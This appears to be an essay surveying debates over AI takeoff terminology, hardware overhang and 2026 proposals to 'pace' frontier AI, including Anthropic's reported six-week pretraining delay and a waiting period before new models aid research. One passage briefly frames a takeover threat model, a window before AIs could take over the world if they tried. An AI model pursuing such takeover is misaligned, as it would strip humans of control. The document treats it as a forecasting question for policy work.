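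The hardware argument confused one reader of OpenAI's statement, who expected very early AGI to leave a lot of spare capacity because companies would still be far from the most computing power they could buy. Someone replied that OpenAI was probably thinking of a different case, in which everyone stops work on AGI for ten years and chips improve so much that a small cluster might be enough to run an AGI. The reader suggested separating a world where researchers work for ten years and then succeed from one where they stop for ten years and then succeed almost at once. People would call both a ten-year timeline, but only the second lets ten years of unused hardware accumulate. The reader's original worry was also reasonable, since Davidson's model links early AGI to a faster takeoff for much the same reason.

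Commenters on the June post tried to put numbers on the third step. One guessed that better chips and better algorithms contribute about equally to progress. A six-month pause in AI research would then let chips improve for six months, and the world would lose about three months later on, at a more advanced level of AI. If a month at that later stage is worth *v* times as much as a month now, the pause gains

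6 − 3*v*

months, measured in present-day months. It is worth having only if *v* is less than 2. Another commenter put *v* at about 10 for safety research, which would make the pause a loss equivalent to 24 months. Both figures are guesses, and the sum changes completely if chip production pauses too, since no spare hardware would build up. The second commenter thought chip factories would be easier to restrain than software, because they depend on a fragile supply chain that runs through several countries.

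The main objection to the argument is that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff. A commenter pointed out that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, while companies' clearest power is to make AGI come sooner. The choice is therefore whether to speed up AGI's arrival and hope that takeoff turns out slow. The commenter imagined two worlds. In one, the technology allows a fast takeoff and AI is hard to make safe, so humanity's chance of survival is 0 percent if companies speed up and 1 percent if they don't. In the other, spare hardware matters a great deal and safety is merely tricky, so speeding up raises the chance from 5 percent to 50. If the two worlds are equally likely, the average chance of survival is 25 percent if companies speed up and 3 percent if they don't.

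That result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the first world is nearly hopeless anyway. If holding back gave a 50 percent chance there, it would be slightly better overall, at 27.5 percent. One of the post's two writers accepted the objection and agreed that companies probably have more control over the date than over takeoff speed.

OpenAI's conduct drew criticism too. In *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, one participant thought that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI closer and made companies race harder, which undermines the hope that early AGI makes coordination easy. Another asked why anyone worried about spare hardware would try to raise money for chip manufacturing, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later did.

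The June post's title also confused a reader, who kept taking "slow, continuous takeoff" to mean a continuous takeoff that comes late and asked why the post didn't just use "continuous". The reply was that "slow" described how long takeoff lasts and "continuous" described how smooth it is. The reader had assumed that "short timelines" referred to the length of takeoff and that "slow" and "continuous" both meant smooth. After the explanation, the reader counted three separate quantities and wanted the post to spell them out.

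### Smooth, sharp, soft or hard

In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024), the LessWrong writer Raymond Arnold asked people to stop using "slow" in Christiano's sense. Arnold had long assumed that a "slow takeoff" was one that finished later. He pointed out that a smooth takeoff might well finish sooner, giving much the same reason as Ward, who had used "gradual" and "sudden" in 2022. Arnold proposed replacing "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp", and found "soft" and "hard" acceptable too. His only objection to "continuous" and "discontinuous" was their length, which he thought would stop people from using them.

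Some readers answered that "fast" was already correct, because speed is the slope of the curve, not the date it ends. One compared driving from Los Angeles to New York on Monday with flying there on Friday. The flight is faster even if the driver arrives first. Someone replied with the example of a friend who phones to ask how soon you can be in New York. If you say that the fastest flight gets in at five and the slowest at two, the friend will be confused, because the question was about arrival. Most conversations about AI also start with the question of when it will arrive.

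The defender of "fast" then offered a better comparison. Someone taking an ice cream cake to a party might say that the train is faster than driving, even though the car would arrive at two and the train, which leaves later, at five. The cake could melt on the way, so the length of the trip matters more than the arrival time. The length of takeoff matters too, because it determines how much time people have to respond between milestones, although a longer takeoff is usually better. The defender still concluded that the existing terms were bad, because listeners who have just been discussing dates will hear "fast" as "soon".

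One commenter objected to Arnold's replacement because "smooth", like "soft" and "gradual", suggests progress steady enough for ordinary people to follow and control, and a smooth takeoff may not be that steady. The commenter suggested "external" for a takeoff that runs through the wider economy and "internal" for one that happens inside an AI system improving itself. Arnold thought those words committed the speaker to a particular theory of how takeoff works.

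"Smooth" and "sharp" also leave out duration, which another commenter considered the most important property. By duration, the commenter meant the time between the first AI useful enough to transform the world and one far beyond human ability in general. The commenter imagined a case where larger training runs alone lead from one to the other, and the two systems arrive a year apart. The first needs 3 × 10³³ operations of raw computation and the second 10³⁴, only 3.3 times as many.

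Suppose that, in this example, the largest training run today uses 10²⁷ operations and the figure grows 3.3-fold every year. The first system would then arrive after about twelve and a half years and superintelligence after about thirteen and a half. Progress follows the same trend throughout, so this takeoff is smooth, but it is also late and lasts only a year. Someone who called it a "smooth takeoff" would be right but would not have told listeners how little time they had.

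Whether a date counts as "late" depends on when the forecast is made. The same commenter expected a smooth, short takeoff to reach superintelligence before 2029, and noted that an identical forecast made in 2000 would have counted as "long timelines". Someone else wanted to keep "long timelines" for dates more than fifty years away or after 2100, because few people outside AI would call five years long.

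Several participants gave up on pairs of words. One person may call a takeoff slow if it lasts more than ten years, and another if it lasts more than six months, and they may not agree on when it begins or ends. One commenter preferred to name two events and estimate the time between them. This commenter cared about the time between senior officials realizing that AGI is approaching and a group of AIs becoming able to take over the world if they tried. Unprecedented government action is most likely in that period. Its length depends partly on who is in office and how well institutions could fight back, so forecasting AI's abilities isn't enough to estimate it. Another participant suggested adding a unit, as in "a months-long takeoff". Arnold accepted that numbers are more precise but thought people could also treat "slow" and "smooth" as matters of degree.

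### Did the words mislead anyone?

They misled people in the field. Arnold and the reader of the June post both misread the phrase, and Scott Alexander admitted to misusing it. In the title of his post, *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, Arnold used "faster" to mean "finishing sooner", but a later commenter associated the word with a steeper curve.

Arnold's larger worry was that policymakers would hear "slow takeoff" and conclude that they had plenty of time. He was willing to bet on real-world consequences, but he gave no example of an official who had made the mistake. A sceptic replied that he greatly overestimated how much the public cares about names on a forum. The evidence supports Arnold's claim about wasted arguments among specialists, but nobody in the discussion had evidence either way about whether the term misled governments.

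Usage has only partly changed. The AI Futures Project and METR now name their milestones and give dates or probabilities, which makes their forecasts easier to compare. But Cotra's recent essay still uses "fast takeoff" and "slow takeoff", and *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) is subtitled "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

The newer policy word, "pace", has brought back much of the same ambiguity. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The following month, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, defined pacing as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability are developed, so their definition concerns dates. In *We Must Pace the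 Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), instead called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, and added that progress would still seem fast.

"Slowing down" can mean delaying AI's arrival or reducing the speed of its development. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported an AI Futures Project plan to slow superintelligence down by delaying it until 2040. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei's proposals amount to slowing to 85, when the driver ought to stop. Slower development only postpones a disaster unless it gives developers time to see the danger.

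### Six weeks that may be worth three days

At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files a thief would need in order to copy it. No incident had prompted the decision.

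Writers used different words for Anthropic's change to its training schedule. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, called it a delay, and StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, called it a pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects "stopping or pausing AI development" as infeasible and undesirable, but wants to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous stretch safely.

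Amodei considered six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He was judging how much the six weeks would set Anthropic back against its competitors. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much they would delay dangerous capabilities. His median was only two to three days, which he thought was slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks, so the model that starts training in January can use what the company learns in that time.

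By this estimate, the measure delays the arrival date very slightly. Its effect on takeoff speed depends on when takeoff is defined to begin. If the start and end are both still ahead, both move by a few days and the time between them hardly changes. If takeoff begins when AI can do 20 percent of AI research, it may already have begun at Anthropic. If so, only the end moves, and takeoff becomes two or three days longer.

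Smoothness barely changes either. Anthropic's next model may come later and be a little better than it would have been in November. At the recent trend of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, six weeks of progress is worth about 1.6 points, so a gain that much larger after a six-week delay would still be on trend. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether there was any delay, since Anthropic might just have finished a round of pretraining and needed its computers for the later stages of training anyway.

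Anthropic's other new measure would do more to slow takeoff. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on improving future models. Amodei recommends that legislation require 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project's model gives these delays if the wait applies throughout takeoff:

| Wait before each new model can help with research | Superhuman AI Researcher | TED-AI | Superintelligence |
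|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | | | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | |

The first two columns of delays are Lifland's medians, which are very uncertain. He generously assumed that the 60-to-90-day wait would begin in January 2027 and cover even small improvements to a model. The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

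The wait delays later milestones more because it applies again to each new generation of models. Each wait delays progress by less than its full length, since researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose the Superhuman AI Researcher would have arrived in January 2028 and TED-AI in July. If the longer wait delayed the first by two months and the second by four, they would arrive in March and November. Takeoff would start two months later and last eight months instead of six.

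A waiting period therefore buys some of its time during takeoff, when time is most valuable according to the June 2023 post. The post also warned that halting large training runs before takeoff could let spare hardware build up, though six weeks is too short for that to matter much.

In September, Amodei hoped that pacing might gain "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities. Gould and Bostock point out that 126 days falls well short of that. In their results, as the wait increases from 14 to 60 days, each additional day delays superintelligence by about two days. If that ratio held for longer waits, companies would have to keep each new model out of AI research for about six months to delay superintelligence by a year.
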